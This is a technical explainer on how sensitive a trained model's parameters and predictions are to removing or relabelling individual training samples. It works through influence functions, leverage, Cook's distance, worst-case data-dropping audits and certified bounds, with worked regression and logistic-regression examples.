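# How Sensitive a Trained Model's Parameters Are to Single Training Samples and Labels, and How That Sensitivity Can Be Bounded

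## What it means for a model's parameters to be sensitive to a sample and its label

A supervised learning algorithm takes a dataset of labelled examples and returns a model. The model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they form the parameter vector θ. Training on a different dataset would generally produce a different θ. The sensitivity of the parameters to a training sample is the distance θ would move if someone deleted that sample, altered it or gave it another label, and then trained the model again.

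Statisticians have studied how much a single observation can distort a fitted model since at least the 1970s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied one of their tools, the influence function, to neural networks. It estimates a sample's effect without retraining the model, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports its use on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. More recent work aims to prove limits on how far θ, or the model's predictions, can move under any change of a specified kind to the training data.

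People want to know this sensitivity for different reasons. Someone debugging a model wants to find the samples that caused a bad prediction. Someone defending against data poisoning wants to know the most damage an attacker could do by planting or altering training samples. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 1% of the data forced misclassifications of the attacker's choosing. A hospital that trains on patient records wants no single record to leave a visible trace in the model. A company that has to honour a deletion request wants to know how much the deleted record still influences θ.

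### Training as a map from data to parameters

A training set D holds n samples, each an input x with a label y. A loss function L compares the model's output on x with y and returns a number, small when the two agree. Training looks for a θ that makes the average loss over D small. The usual method is gradient descent. The gradient ∇L is the list of the loss's slopes, one per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the algorithm takes a small step the other way:

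θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (average of ∇L(x, y; θₜ) over a batch of samples)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Sosnin and colleagues write the whole training procedure as a function θ = M(D). The leave-one-out effect of a sample is M(D without the sample) − M(D).

M also depends on the random starting point and the order in which the samples arrive, though the notation omits both. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) also lists GPU noise. Two runs on identical data can therefore end at different parameters, and in a simple comparison of runs with and without a sample, this variation would be mistaken for the sample's effect. Sosnin and colleagues hold the order, starting point and training settings fixed, so their results are valid only under those conditions. Paul and colleagues averaged their scores over ten independent training runs and found that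 scores from a single network worked less well.

How far θ moves also depends on the rest of the dataset. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of all n samples sum to zero. Deleting one sample upsets this balance, and θ shifts until the remaining gradients sum to zero again. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, describes how quickly the balance returns as θ moves. θ may have to move much further in a flat direction than in a strongly curved one. Koh and Liang call this effect the "resistance" of the other training points, and their influence-function formula is essentially the sample's gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Hessian. For linear regression, the shift can be calculated exactly and depends largely on a quantity called leverage.

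### Four changes and three kinds of label

"Changing a sample" can mean at least four things, and results about one of them do not automatically hold for another.

- **Removal** deletes the sample. In the average loss this amounts to lowering its weight by 1/n.
- **Replacement** swaps the sample for any other, with a new input and a new label. An attacker who can insert whatever they like has this power.
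- **A bounded change of the input** moves x by at most some distance ε and leaves y alone, as when someone alters the pixels of an image too slightly for a person to notice.
- **A change of label** leaves x alone and alters y.

A perturbation model defines which of these changes are allowed and how many samples they can affect, for example "at most one label flipped". Sosnin and colleagues use one perturbation model for changes to both inputs and labels, with a separate limit for each. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) gives the label change its own formula, which makes sense when the errors come from annotators. Because a class label cannot change by a small amount, Koh and Liang gradually shift weight from the old version of the sample to the new one, which lets them use derivatives.

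The labels differ in origin too. A recorded label comes from a source such as a diagnosis or a human annotator. A flipped label is a recorded label that has been changed to another class, by mistake or maliciously. A predicted label is the output of a model, possibly an earlier version of the one being trained, and can be a single class or a full set of probabilities such as 70% cat, 20% fox, 10% dog. Flipping a *prediction* differs from flipping a label because it leaves every label in the dataset unchanged. *DIVINE* (2021) describes a score that measures how much the training loss rises when the parameters are chosen to fit the data as well as possible while changing the model's prediction for one chosen point.

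### The pull of one sample

For classifiers, the effect of a label on a training step has a simple closed form. The network produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where y is the labelled class. Written in logits, this loss is −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Its slope with respect to zₖ is pₖ − 1 if k is the labelled class and pₖ otherwise. The vector of slopes is therefore p − e_y, where e_y is the one-hot vector with 1 in position y and 0 elsewhere.

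The parameters act on the loss only through the logits. Let J be the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every logit with respect to every parameter. The chain rule then gives the gradient for one sample:

∇L = Jᵀ(p − e_y)

In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) interprets the gap between the prediction p and the label e_y as a force that each sample exerts on the model. The force points towards the label and weakens as the prediction approaches it.

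Suppose there are three classes and a sample is labeled class 1. Removing the sample removes its gradient contribution, which is proportional to p − e₁, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and e₁ is the one-hot vector for class 1. Changing the label to class 2 instead replaces p − e₁ with p − e₂, a change of e₁ − e₂ = (1, −1, 0).

| Situation | p | p − e₁, lost on removal | Length | Length of the change on a flip to class 2 |
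|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.82 | 1.41 |
| Confident and right | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | (−0.10, 0.07, 0.03) | 0.13 | 1.41 |
| Very confident and right | (0.99, 0.007, 0.003) | (−0.01, 0.007, 0.003) | 0.013 | 1.41 |
| Prediction contradicts the record | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | (−0.95, 0.90, 0.05) | 1.31 | 1.41 |

The last column is constant because p cancels. In general, flipping a label from y to y′ changes the sample's gradient by Jᵀ(e_y − e_y′), however confident the model is. For the sample in the third row, flipping the label changes the gradient about a hundred times as much as deleting the sample would. A sample can therefore look dispensable by every test based on removal and still do considerable damage if its label is wrong.

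The two-class case works the same way. For logistic regression with labels +1 and −1, Koh and Liang give the gradient as −σ(−yθᵀx)·yx, where σ is the logistic function. Changing the label from +1 to −1 changes the gradient by [σ(θᵀx) + σ(−θᵀx)]·x, which equals x because the two bracketed terms sum to 1.

The same formula works for a label that assigns a probability to each class, with the probability vector q replacing e_y. If a teacher model supplies q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for a record originally labeled class 1, the change is e₁ − q = (0.3, −0.2, −0.1). Its length is 0.37, roughly a quarter of the length of the change from a label flip. If q equals the model's current prediction p, the sample's gradient is zero.

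All of this applies to a single θ. The sample in the third row had a large gradient when the model was untrained, but J changes during training, which is why Paul and colleagues say that extending their analysis from one step to many is complicated. For one step, they prove that removing a sample changes how fast the loss on any other example falls, and that this change is at most a constant times the length of the removed sample's gradient. A small gradient therefore guarantees a small effect, but a large gradient may also have a small effect because other samples' gradients may cancel it.

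Even so, the length of p − e_y is informative. Paul and colleagues computed it a few epochs (passes through the data) into training and were able to discard the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with no loss of test accuracy. They also found that dropping a few of the highest-scoring images improved performance, more so after they had corrupted some labels. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) measures sensitivity by multiplying the prediction error by a variance, and applies this score to a ResNet-50, an image classifier. Among pictures labelled "great white shark", those with low scores mostly showed typical sharks, while those with high scores were unusual and some were possibly mislabelled.

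### This dataset or any dataset

Sensitivity can be measured at a given dataset or across all possible datasets. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011) defines the local sensitivity of a function f at a dataset D as the largest change in f(D) that replacing one entry of D can cause. Global sensitivity, which the paper takes from *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016), is the maximum local sensitivity over all possible datasets.

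The median shows how local and global sensitivity can differ. Suppose all entries lie between 0 and 100. The dataset 48, 50, 51, 53, 60 has median 51, and replacing one entry can't move the median below 50 or above 53, so the local sensitivity is 2. The global sensitivity is 100, because changing one 0 to 100 in the dataset 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 moves the median from 0 to 100. Local sensitivity can also change sharply between datasets that differ in one entry. It is 0 for the dataset 0, 0, 0, 0, 100, but changing one 0 to 100 gives 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, where it is 100.

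Training is also such a function, with M in place of the median. Someone debugging or auditing a model has one dataset and one model, so they care about local sensitivity, or about something narrower, such as the effect of one named sample. Privacy guarantees must hold no matter whose records are in the dataset, so differential privacy, which limits how much one record can shift the distribution of an algorithm's output, traditionally starts from global sensitivity. Sosnin and colleagues argue that this often adds far more noise than a locally stable model needs.

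### Estimates and sound bounds

One way to measure sensitivity is to change the data and retrain the model. With 50,000 images in ten classes, there are 450,000 ways to change one label and about 100 billion ways to change two. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) calls trying every subset impractical and instead estimates the parameter change from gradients and the Hessian, as influence functions do. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (2023) also describes such local calculations as an alternative that requires less computation than repeated retraining.

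An estimate may be too high or too low, but a sound bound is never smaller than the true worst case over the changes that the perturbation model allows. Suppose a prediction is safe as long as θ moves by less than 1, and the worst single label flip moves it by 0.3. A sound bound of 0.8 proves the prediction safe, even though it is well above 0.3. A sound bound of 40 is also correct, but it is vacuous, meaning too loose to be useful. An estimate of 0.25 is closer to the true value than either bound, but it does not prove the prediction safe, because the same method might have returned 0.25 when the true value was 1.2. Estimates are better for ranking samples by importance, but they are a weak defence against an attacker who will look for cases where the estimate fails.

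Sosnin and colleagues obtain their bounds without searching through datasets. They enclose the reachable parameter set, meaning every θ that training could produce under the allowed changes, in a larger and simpler region. Any property that holds throughout the region holds for every allowed dataset, and a proof of this kind is called a certificate. The region also contains parameters that no allowed dataset would produce, and if it contains too many of them, the certificate fails even when the property holds for every allowed dataset.

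### Moving parameters and moving predictions

θ can change a lot without changing the model's predictions. For example, a network with one input and two hidden units computes f(x) = a₁·σ(w₁x) + a₂·σ(w₂x), where σ here is the ReLU function, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the first unit has w₁ = 2 and a₁ = 1, and the second has w₂ = −1 and a₂ = 3. Swapping the two units moves the vector (w₁, w₂, a₁, a₂) from (2, −1, 1, 3) to (−1, 2, 3, 1), a distance of 5.1, which is more than the length of the original vector. Every prediction stays the same because the swap only reorders the terms of the sum.

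*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) calls any such transformation a parameter space symmetry. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes this symmetry and another in ReLU networks, where multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 also leaves the output unchanged. According to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), networks trained on the same data from different starting points lie far apart in parameter space yet express similar functions, and some of that distance may disappear once the hidden units are put in matching order. If the starting point is fixed and only one sample is altered, two units are unlikely to swap cleanly, but the parameters could plausibly drift along directions that barely affect the output.

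A tiny shift in θ can also change the predicted class if two classes are almost tied on a test input. To first order, the logits on a test input change by J·Δθ, where J is the Jacobian at that input, so the change depends on how much of Δθ lies in directions that affect those logits. After one step on a training sample, it depends on how much the Jacobians of the training and test inputs overlap. When Ren trained a network for one step on a handwritten 4, the probability it assigned to "4" rose noticeably on an image of a 9 but hardly changed on a 0.

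This makes raw parameter distance a doubtful measure for many purposes. *DIVINE* notes that it may be irrelevant to debugging once θ has even a moderate number of entries. *TPV* (2025) instead measures how much predictions vary when the parameters are perturbed, and compares models trained with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Its measure identified the training recipe most robust to label noise, while sharpness, a common measure of curvature, did not. Certificates need an extra step, because a proof that θ stays within some region does not by itself guarantee any prediction. Sosnin and colleagues therefore bound the logits of a given test input over the entire region, and certify the prediction only if no θ in the region can change it.

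## Linear regression: the effect of a sample and a label computed exactly

For linear regression, the map M from data to parameters is a short formula. We can use it to compute the exact effect of removing or relabelling a sample without retraining, and then check the estimation methods used for larger models against these exact results.

Four samples (x, y), each an input and its label, are enough to show most of the effects of a sample and a label: (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (10, 4). The model is y = θx, a line through the origin with one parameter, θ. The first three samples lie exactly on the line y = x. The fourth lies far to the right of them and well below that line.

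### Least squares and leverage

Least squares picks the θ that minimises the sum of squared errors, Σ(yⱼ − θxⱼ)². At the minimum the derivative is zero, so Σxⱼ(yⱼ − θxⱼ) = 0, which gives

θ = Σxⱼyⱼ / Σxⱼ²

Here Σxⱼyⱼ = 54 and Σxⱼ² = 114, so θ = 0.474. Without the last of the four samples, both sums are 14 and θ = 1, so including that sample cuts the slope by more than half.

With several inputs per sample, let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs and y the list of labels. The solution becomes θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, provided the inverse exists. The model's predictions on its own training inputs are then ŷ = Xθ = Hy, with

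H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

Statisticians call H the hat matrix because it turns y into ŷ. Its i-th diagonal entry, hᵢ, is the leverage of sample i. If the label yᵢ rises by 1, the prediction for that sample rises by hᵢ. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the inputs. The leverages of all samples add up to the number of parameters. In the example, hᵢ = xᵢ²/114, so the last sample has a leverage of 0.877 and the other three leverages add up to 0.123.

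### How far a changed label can move θ

The formula for θ is linear in the labels. Changing yᵢ by δ moves θ by exactly δxᵢ/Σxⱼ², whatever the other labels are. If the perturbation model lets label i change by at most ν, then

|change in θ| ≤ ν|xᵢ| / Σxⱼ²

This certificate is tight, because changing the label by exactly ν reaches the bound. Changing the first label can move the slope by at most ν/114, or 0.0088ν, while changing the last can move it by up to 0.0877ν, ten times as much. An attacker could bring the slope down to zero by lowering the last label from 4 to −1.4, but would have to lower the first from 1 to −53 to get the same result.

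The bound does not depend on the current labels, just as the effect of a label flip on a classifier's gradient did not depend on the model's confidence. It therefore holds for every set of labels on these inputs. It does not cover changes to the inputs, which also appear in the denominator.

When several labels change, their effects add. If an attacker can alter any two labels by up to ν each, the parameter moves most when they choose the two samples with the largest |x|, and it then changes by at most (10 + 3)ν/114 = 0.114ν. With more parameters, the same reasoning applies to any single coefficient or prediction, because each label has a fixed multiplier. The worst k labels are the ones whose multipliers are largest in absolute value.

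### Removal as a change of label

Suppose training without sample i gives parameters θ₋ᵢ. If sample i is then put back with θ₋ᵢ's prediction as its label, training on the full dataset gives exactly θ₋ᵢ again, because θ₋ᵢ already minimises the squared error on the other samples and has no error on sample i, so it also minimises the total.

In the example, the model trained without the last sample predicts 10 for x = 10. Replacing that sample's label, 4, with 10 makes Σxⱼyⱼ = 114, so θ = 114/114 = 1, the same as after removing the sample.

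Since removal is equivalent to a label change, and label changes act linearly, the effect of removal follows in a few lines. Let eᵢ = yᵢ − ŷᵢ be the residual, the error of the model that trained on the sample. Let dᵢ be the error on that sample of the model that never saw it. Relabelling changes yᵢ by −dᵢ, which moves the prediction for sample i by −hᵢdᵢ. The prediction must end up equal to the new label, so ŷᵢ − hᵢdᵢ = yᵢ − dᵢ, and therefore eᵢ = (1 − hᵢ)dᵢ. Substituting dᵢ = eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) gives the deletion formula:

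θ₋ᵢ − θ = −(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ · eᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

The last sample has residual eᵢ = 4 − 4.74 = −0.74, and dividing this by 1 − 0.877 gives dᵢ = −6. Removing the sample therefore raises the slope by 10 × 6/114 = 0.526, from 0.474 to 1.

The relation eᵢ = (1 − hᵢ)dᵢ also explains why residuals are a poor way to find problematic samples. A sample with high leverage pulls the line towards itself, so its residual is only a small fraction of dᵢ. The last sample's residual is smaller than those of (2, 2) and (3, 3), which are 1.05 and 1.58. Choosing the sample with the largest residual would therefore single out (3, 3), one of the three samples that agree perfectly.

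### The first-order estimate and Cook's distance

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator with respect to the data, as a measure of local robustness. For a single sample this means giving it a weight w and asking how θ responds as w moves away from 1. With weight w on the last sample, the slope in the example is

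θ(w) = (14 + 40w) / (14 + 100w)

At w = 1, the derivative of the fitted slope with respect to w is −0.065. Extrapolating linearly to w = 0 gives an estimated slope after removal of 0.474 + 0.065 ≈ 0.538, but the true value is 1. The estimate is too low because the slope barely changes at first as w decreases, then climbs steeply. It is 0.531 at w = 0.5 and 0.75 at w = 0.1, so almost half of the total increase happens between w = 0.1 and w = 0.

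In general, the first-order estimate is −(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢeᵢ, which is the deletion formula without the division by 1 − hᵢ. The estimate uses the curvature of the loss on the full dataset, which in this example is proportional to 114. Removing the sample reduces this to 14, so the true shift is 114/14 ≈ 8 times the estimate. For losses other than squared error, the curvature also depends on θ, and a formula this simple is no longer exact.

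*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that many researchers regard influence functions as accurate for linear models and have overlooked this factor. The factor can change the ranking of samples as well as the sizes of their effects. In one of the paper's small examples, the influence function ranks one point highest, but removing a different point, the one with the highest leverage, changes the prediction most.

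The first-order estimate gives the exact effect of relabeling the last sample with the *current* model's own prediction, 4.74. This changes the label by −eᵢ, so θ moves by −(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢeᵢ, and retraining gives 61.37/114 = 0.538. The relabeled sample is still in the dataset and keeps the line close to where it was. Relabeling removes the sample's influence completely only if the new label is the prediction of a model trained without the sample.

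Each round of self-relabelling multiplies the slope's remaining distance to θ = 1 by the leverage, h = 0.877, so the slope reaches 0.858 after ten rounds and comes within 0.01 of 1 only after 31. Hu and colleagues prove that higher-order estimates of the effect of removing a sample correspond to truncating the series 1 + h + h² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − h). In this example, t rounds of relabelling give the t-th-order estimate.

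Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, combined residual and leverage in a single measure of a sample's effect on the fit, now known as Cook's distance:

Dᵢ = eᵢ²hᵢ / (p s² (1 − hᵢ)²)

Dᵢ is the sum of the squared changes in all the predictions when sample i is removed, divided by p s², where p is the number of parameters and s² is the estimated variance of the errors. A common rule of thumb is to inspect samples with Dᵢ above 1.

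| Sample | Leverage | Residual | θ without it | First-order estimate | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.009 | 0.53 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.002 |
| (2, 2) | 0.035 | 1.05 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.03 |
| (3, 3) | 0.079 | 1.58 | 0.429 | 0.432 | 0.16 |
| (10, 4) | 0.877 | −0.74 | 1.000 | 0.538 | 21.4 |

The estimate is nearly exact for the first three samples. With many samples and few parameters, the average leverage is small, so the missing factor matters only for unusual inputs.

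### Dropping a small share of the data

One sample can decide the result of a very large study too, even when its leverage is tiny. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, asked how far a published result could move at most if a small share of the data, such as 1%, were dropped. They compute a first-order score for every sample, delete the samples with the largest scores in the direction of interest, and refit the model. If the refitted result has changed sign, this proves the original result is fragile, but if it hasn't, deleting another set of the same size might still change the sign.

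Their most striking case is a randomised trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The regression has two parameters, an intercept and the effect of access to loans on business profit. The estimated effect was −4.55 dollars per two weeks (adjusted for purchasing power), with a standard error of 5.88, so it was not statistically significant. Removing a single household changed the estimate to +0.4. Removing 15 changed it to +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, which is significant and has the opposite sign to the original estimate.

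The first-order score for that one household was 4.95, and removing the household shifted the estimate by exactly that amount. The score is accurate when leverage is low. In a regression on a yes-or-no treatment, a household's leverage is one divided by the size of its group, or about 1/8,000 here if the two groups were about equal. The household's influence came from its residual instead. Removing it reduced the standard error from 5.88 to 3.19, which suggests that its recorded profit was extreme.

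Broderick and colleagues also found statistically significant results that depend on less than 1% of the sample, for example in a well-known study of Medicaid in Oregon. This is perhaps more alarming than a flipped sign on an insignificant estimate. Other results they examined held even after removing 5% or 10% of the sample.

Standard errors don't measure this kind of fragility because they shrink as the dataset grows, while the effect of dropping a fixed share of the samples does not. The standard error is τ/√n, where τ is the noise level of the problem. To first order, dropping a share α of the samples can move the estimate by up to τ√(α(1 − α)). For 1% of the samples, this limit is about 0.1τ at any n, and the largest change possible in a given dataset depends on how heavy the tails of the scores are. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96τ/√n to either side of the estimate, or about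 0.02τ with 10,000 samples. An estimate of 0.03τ would then be statistically significant, but dropping a well-chosen 1% of the samples could still overturn the result, even if the linear model were exactly right.

Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, worked out when such fragility should cause suspicion. They assume that the samples are independent draws from one distribution without heavy tails, and that the inputs are not close to redundant. Then, with high probability, removing *any* k samples shifts θ in any one direction by at most order (k/n)·log(n/k), which is small when k is a small fraction of n. They also prove that least squares is not robust when k is a fixed share of n, in agreement with Broderick and colleagues. If a handful of samples among thousands can overturn a result, one of the assumptions has probably failed.

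They tested this on six regressions from a study of cash transfers to Mexican villages. In one of them, removing 5 of 4,543 households reverses the sign of the effect. Across the six, the most extreme household removed had recorded consumption 13 to 33 standard deviations above the mean. Azar and colleagues then replaced squared error with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors and so limits the influence of any one label. In five of the regressions, reversing the sign then took roughly two to six times as many removals. In the sixth, removing five households was still enough, but that effect had not been significant to begin with. Broderick and colleagues had found on data from the same study that trimming outliers in the outcome does not necessarily reduce the sensitivity, so discarding extreme labels may be less effective than limiting their influence.

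### Why the worst set is hard to find

For labels, sorting a list finds the worst k changes. Removals do not add up in this way, because each one also changes the curvature that the remaining samples provide. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give the exact effect of removing a set S from a regression with one slope:

θ₋S − θ = −(Σ xᵢeᵢ over S) / (Σ xⱼ² over the samples outside S)

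The numerator is a sum of scores, but the denominator shrinks with each removal, so the effect of removing a sample depends on which others have been removed.

Trying every set is as impractical here as it was for label flips. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) estimates that trying every way to drop 16 households out of 16,500 would take more than 10⁴⁶ years at one second per analysis.

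Scoring samples one at a time is fast, but similar samples can mask one another's influence. Adding two more copies of (10, 4) to the example gives six samples and a slope of 134/314 = 0.427. Removing one copy moves the slope by only 0.013, because the other two still pull the fit toward them. Removing (3, 3) moves it by 0.017. Every one-at-a-time measure based on the size of the shift, including Cook's distance, therefore ranks (3, 3), a perfectly good sample, as the most influential. Removing the three highest-ranked samples, (3, 3) and two of the copies, changes the slope by 0.002, while removing all three copies changes it by 0.573.

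A greedy search removes the top-ranked sample, refits, ranks again and repeats. Here it does little better, deleting (3, 3), then (2, 2), then (1, 1), and ending at a slope of 0.4. Both methods would find the copies if they were restricted to upward shifts. But Konrad and Kuschnig give a five-point example in which greedy search fails even with the direction fixed. It first removes the point with the largest individual effect, while the most influential set of three consists of other points, none of which stands out on its own.

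How well greedy search works in practice depends on the goal. Huang and colleagues tested whether methods detect when removing under 1% of the data can overturn a conclusion, and only greedy search passed all their tests. Konrad and Kuschnig looked for the set of samples whose removal shifts the result most. In their applications, greedy search usually came close to the largest possible shift but often chose different samples. In a microcredit trial in Mongolia, it made a poor choice early and never recovered.

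For a single slope θ, Konrad and Kuschnig can find the exact set of k samples whose removal changes it most. To find the largest fall in θ, they start with a guess η for its size and give each sample the score xᵢeᵢ + ηxᵢ². The first term is the sample's direct contribution, and the second accounts for the curvature lost when the sample is removed. They take the k samples with the highest scores, compute the true shift from removing them, use it as the new η, and repeat until the set stops changing. For the largest rise, they reverse the sign of the first term. On the six samples above, the search for a rise selects the three copies at the first step. With a million samples and 100,000 removals, the procedure takes less than a fifth of a second. If the regression includes control variables, however, the procedure is exact only when the adjustment for those controls stays fixed as samples are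 removed.

### Audits that prove a minimum

Finding 50 samples whose removal reverses a result shows that 50 are enough, but a smaller set might also be enough. A claim that a result is robust needs a lower bound, a proof that no set below a given size would reverse it. In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Freund and Hopkins (2023) found published papers that had mistaken upper bounds for lower bounds. One, on incarceration in the American South, used the heuristic of Broderick and colleagues to report that at least 19% of the data would have to be removed before its conclusion changed. Freund and Hopkins found a set of under 6% that was enough.

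In *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) showed how hard the lower bound is to compute in general. They studied the least total weight that must be removed from the samples to bring a chosen coefficient to zero, where each sample can be removed partly or entirely. Their exact algorithm takes time n to a power of order d³, where n is the number of samples and d the number of inputs, so it is practical only for very small d. They also proved that, under a standard conjecture of complexity theory, every exact algorithm needs time n to a power that grows at least in proportion to d. Their faster approximate algorithms worked on house-price regressions with two inputs, and certified that some conclusions would hold even if half the dataset were removed.

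Freund and Hopkins used a general-purpose optimisation solver on the problem, which divides the possibilities into regions and keeps an upper and a lower bound for each. The solver found exact answers for all seven microcredit trials, but on many economic datasets with more than two or three inputs, it produced no useful lower bound in a reasonable time. A second method, based on eigenvalues, proved that at least 10% of the samples must be removed from an artificial dataset with four inputs, but it gave no improvement on real data.

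*Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) gives the first useful certificates for real datasets with many inputs. Its algorithm, ACRE, separates the first-order effect of removing samples from the higher-order effects and bounds both over all sets of a given size. The bounds hold for any dataset, and the running time grows roughly as n²d.

The deletion formula can fail when a regression includes categories. Suppose each country has its own 0-or-1 input, and one country has a single sample. That sample has leverage h = 1, so the formula divides by 1 − h = 0, because without the sample no data remain to determine the country's coefficient. Removing every sample of a larger category also leaves its coefficient undetermined, and ACRE's bounds become very loose on such data. A second algorithm, OHARE, handles the categories separately. The table compares its lower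 bounds with the smallest sets that earlier heuristics had found.

| Regression | Samples | Smallest set found that reverses the sign | Lower bound from OHARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers, non-poor households, period 8 | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, non-poor households, period 9 | 3,769 | 21 | 17 |
| Cash transfers, poor households, period 10 | 10,368 | 555 | 178 |
| Oregon health insurance, health not poor | 23,361 | 149 | 40 |
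| Accuracy of growth figures in democracies and dictatorships | 3,895 | 110 | 29 |

In the first row the two numbers are equal, so the exact answer is five. The last regression has 209 inputs, more than 200 of which encode categories, and the audit took 25 seconds. Removing a certain 2.8% of its samples reverses the conclusion, and Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that removing 0.7% or less never does. It is not known whether removing some set between those sizes would reverse it.

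## Regularised logistic regression: estimates and guaranteed bounds

Logistic regression is the classification counterpart of least squares. For an input x, it gives class 1 the probability p = σ(θᵀx), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and class 0 the remaining 1 − p. Training minimises

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

Here ℓᵢ is the cross-entropy loss on sample i, and the last term is a penalty on large parameters, with strength λ. No formula gives the θ that minimises J, so finding the exact effect of a sample requires retraining. But J is convex, and the penalty ensures that it has a single minimum. Any optimiser run for long enough reaches that minimum, regardless of its starting point or the order of the samples, so retraining avoids the variation between runs that makes neural networks harder to compare.

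The loss on one sample has gradient (p − y)x and Hessian p(1 − p)xxᵀ. The label y appears in the gradient but not in the Hessian, so relabelling is easier to analyse than removal.

This example reuses the four inputs from the linear example, with 1, 2 and 3 in class 1, 10 in class 0, and λ = 0.1. The last sample outweighs the other three, so training gives a negative θ, −0.072, and the model predicts class 0 for every positive input. Removing that sample while keeping the weight of the others at 1/4 raises θ to 1.198, a change of 1.270.

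### The influence function from the optimality condition

Suppose sample i receives a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises J + εℓᵢ. At the new minimum θ(ε), the gradient is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇ℓᵢ(θ(ε)) = 0

Now differentiate with respect to ε and set ε = 0. The first term gives H·dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian of J, penalty included. The second gives ∇ℓᵢ(θ), since its other part still carries the factor ε. Solving for the derivative yields the influence function:

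dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ)

Removing the sample means setting ε = −1/n, as Koh and Liang point out, so the estimated effect of removal is

θ₋ᵢ − θ ≈ (1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ) = −(1/n)(yᵢ − pᵢ)H⁻¹xᵢ

This has the same form as the first-order estimate for linear regression, with yᵢ − pᵢ as the residual. Koh and Liang tested it on logistic regression with 55,000 handwritten digits. They picked a misclassified test image, took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on its loss, and retrained without each one in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. In the four-sample example, by contrast, the estimate is 0.127, a tenth of the true shift.

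### A Newton step restores the missing curvature

As in linear regression, the influence estimate does not account for the curvature lost when the sample is removed. A Newton step does, by approximating the objective without sample i as a quadratic around the old θ and moving to the minimum of that quadratic. At the old θ, this objective has gradient −∇ℓᵢ/n and Hessian H₋ᵢ = H − (1/n)pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ, so the step is (1/n)H₋ᵢ⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

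Computing this does not require a second matrix inversion. Multiplying H₋ᵢ by H⁻¹xᵢ gives (1 − hᵢ)xᵢ, where

hᵢ = (1/n)pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ

The Newton step is therefore the influence estimate divided by 1 − hᵢ. Here hᵢ corresponds to leverage in linear regression, but it also depends on the model's confidence. A sample that the model classifies with near certainty has pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) close to zero, so it adds almost no curvature, however unusual its input.

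Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, derived measures of a sample's effect from quantities already computed when fitting the model. A Newton step is exact for least squares, where the loss is quadratic, but not for logistic regression, where p(1 − p) changes with θ. In the example, h is 0.851, and dividing by 1 − h raises the estimate from 0.127 to 0.848. The estimate is still below 1.270 because the curvature decreases as θ grows, which a single step does not account for.

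Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, tested how much the correction matters on real data. They trained logistic regressions on images, emails and sound recordings, and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the samples. They estimated the effect of removing each set by adding up the Newton steps for its individual samples, so each sample still has a single score. These sums agreed well with the results of retraining, while influence functions typically underestimated the effect.

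The difference was large when the number of features d was close to or above the number of samples n. In classifying dogs and fish, with 1,800 images and 2,048 features, influence functions became accurate only under a strong penalty. Rubinstein and Hopkins also planted mislabelled images, such as a car labelled "truck", and estimated how removing each one would change the prediction for that same image. Influence functions again underestimated the change, which is a drawback for anyone using them to find poisoned samples.

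### Relabelling with the model's own probability

Suppose we keep sample i but replace its label with the probability pᵢ that the current model predicts. Its gradient at the current θ is then zero, as if the sample had been removed, but its Hessian is unchanged. A Newton step on the relabelled dataset is therefore (1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, which is also the influence estimate for removing sample i.

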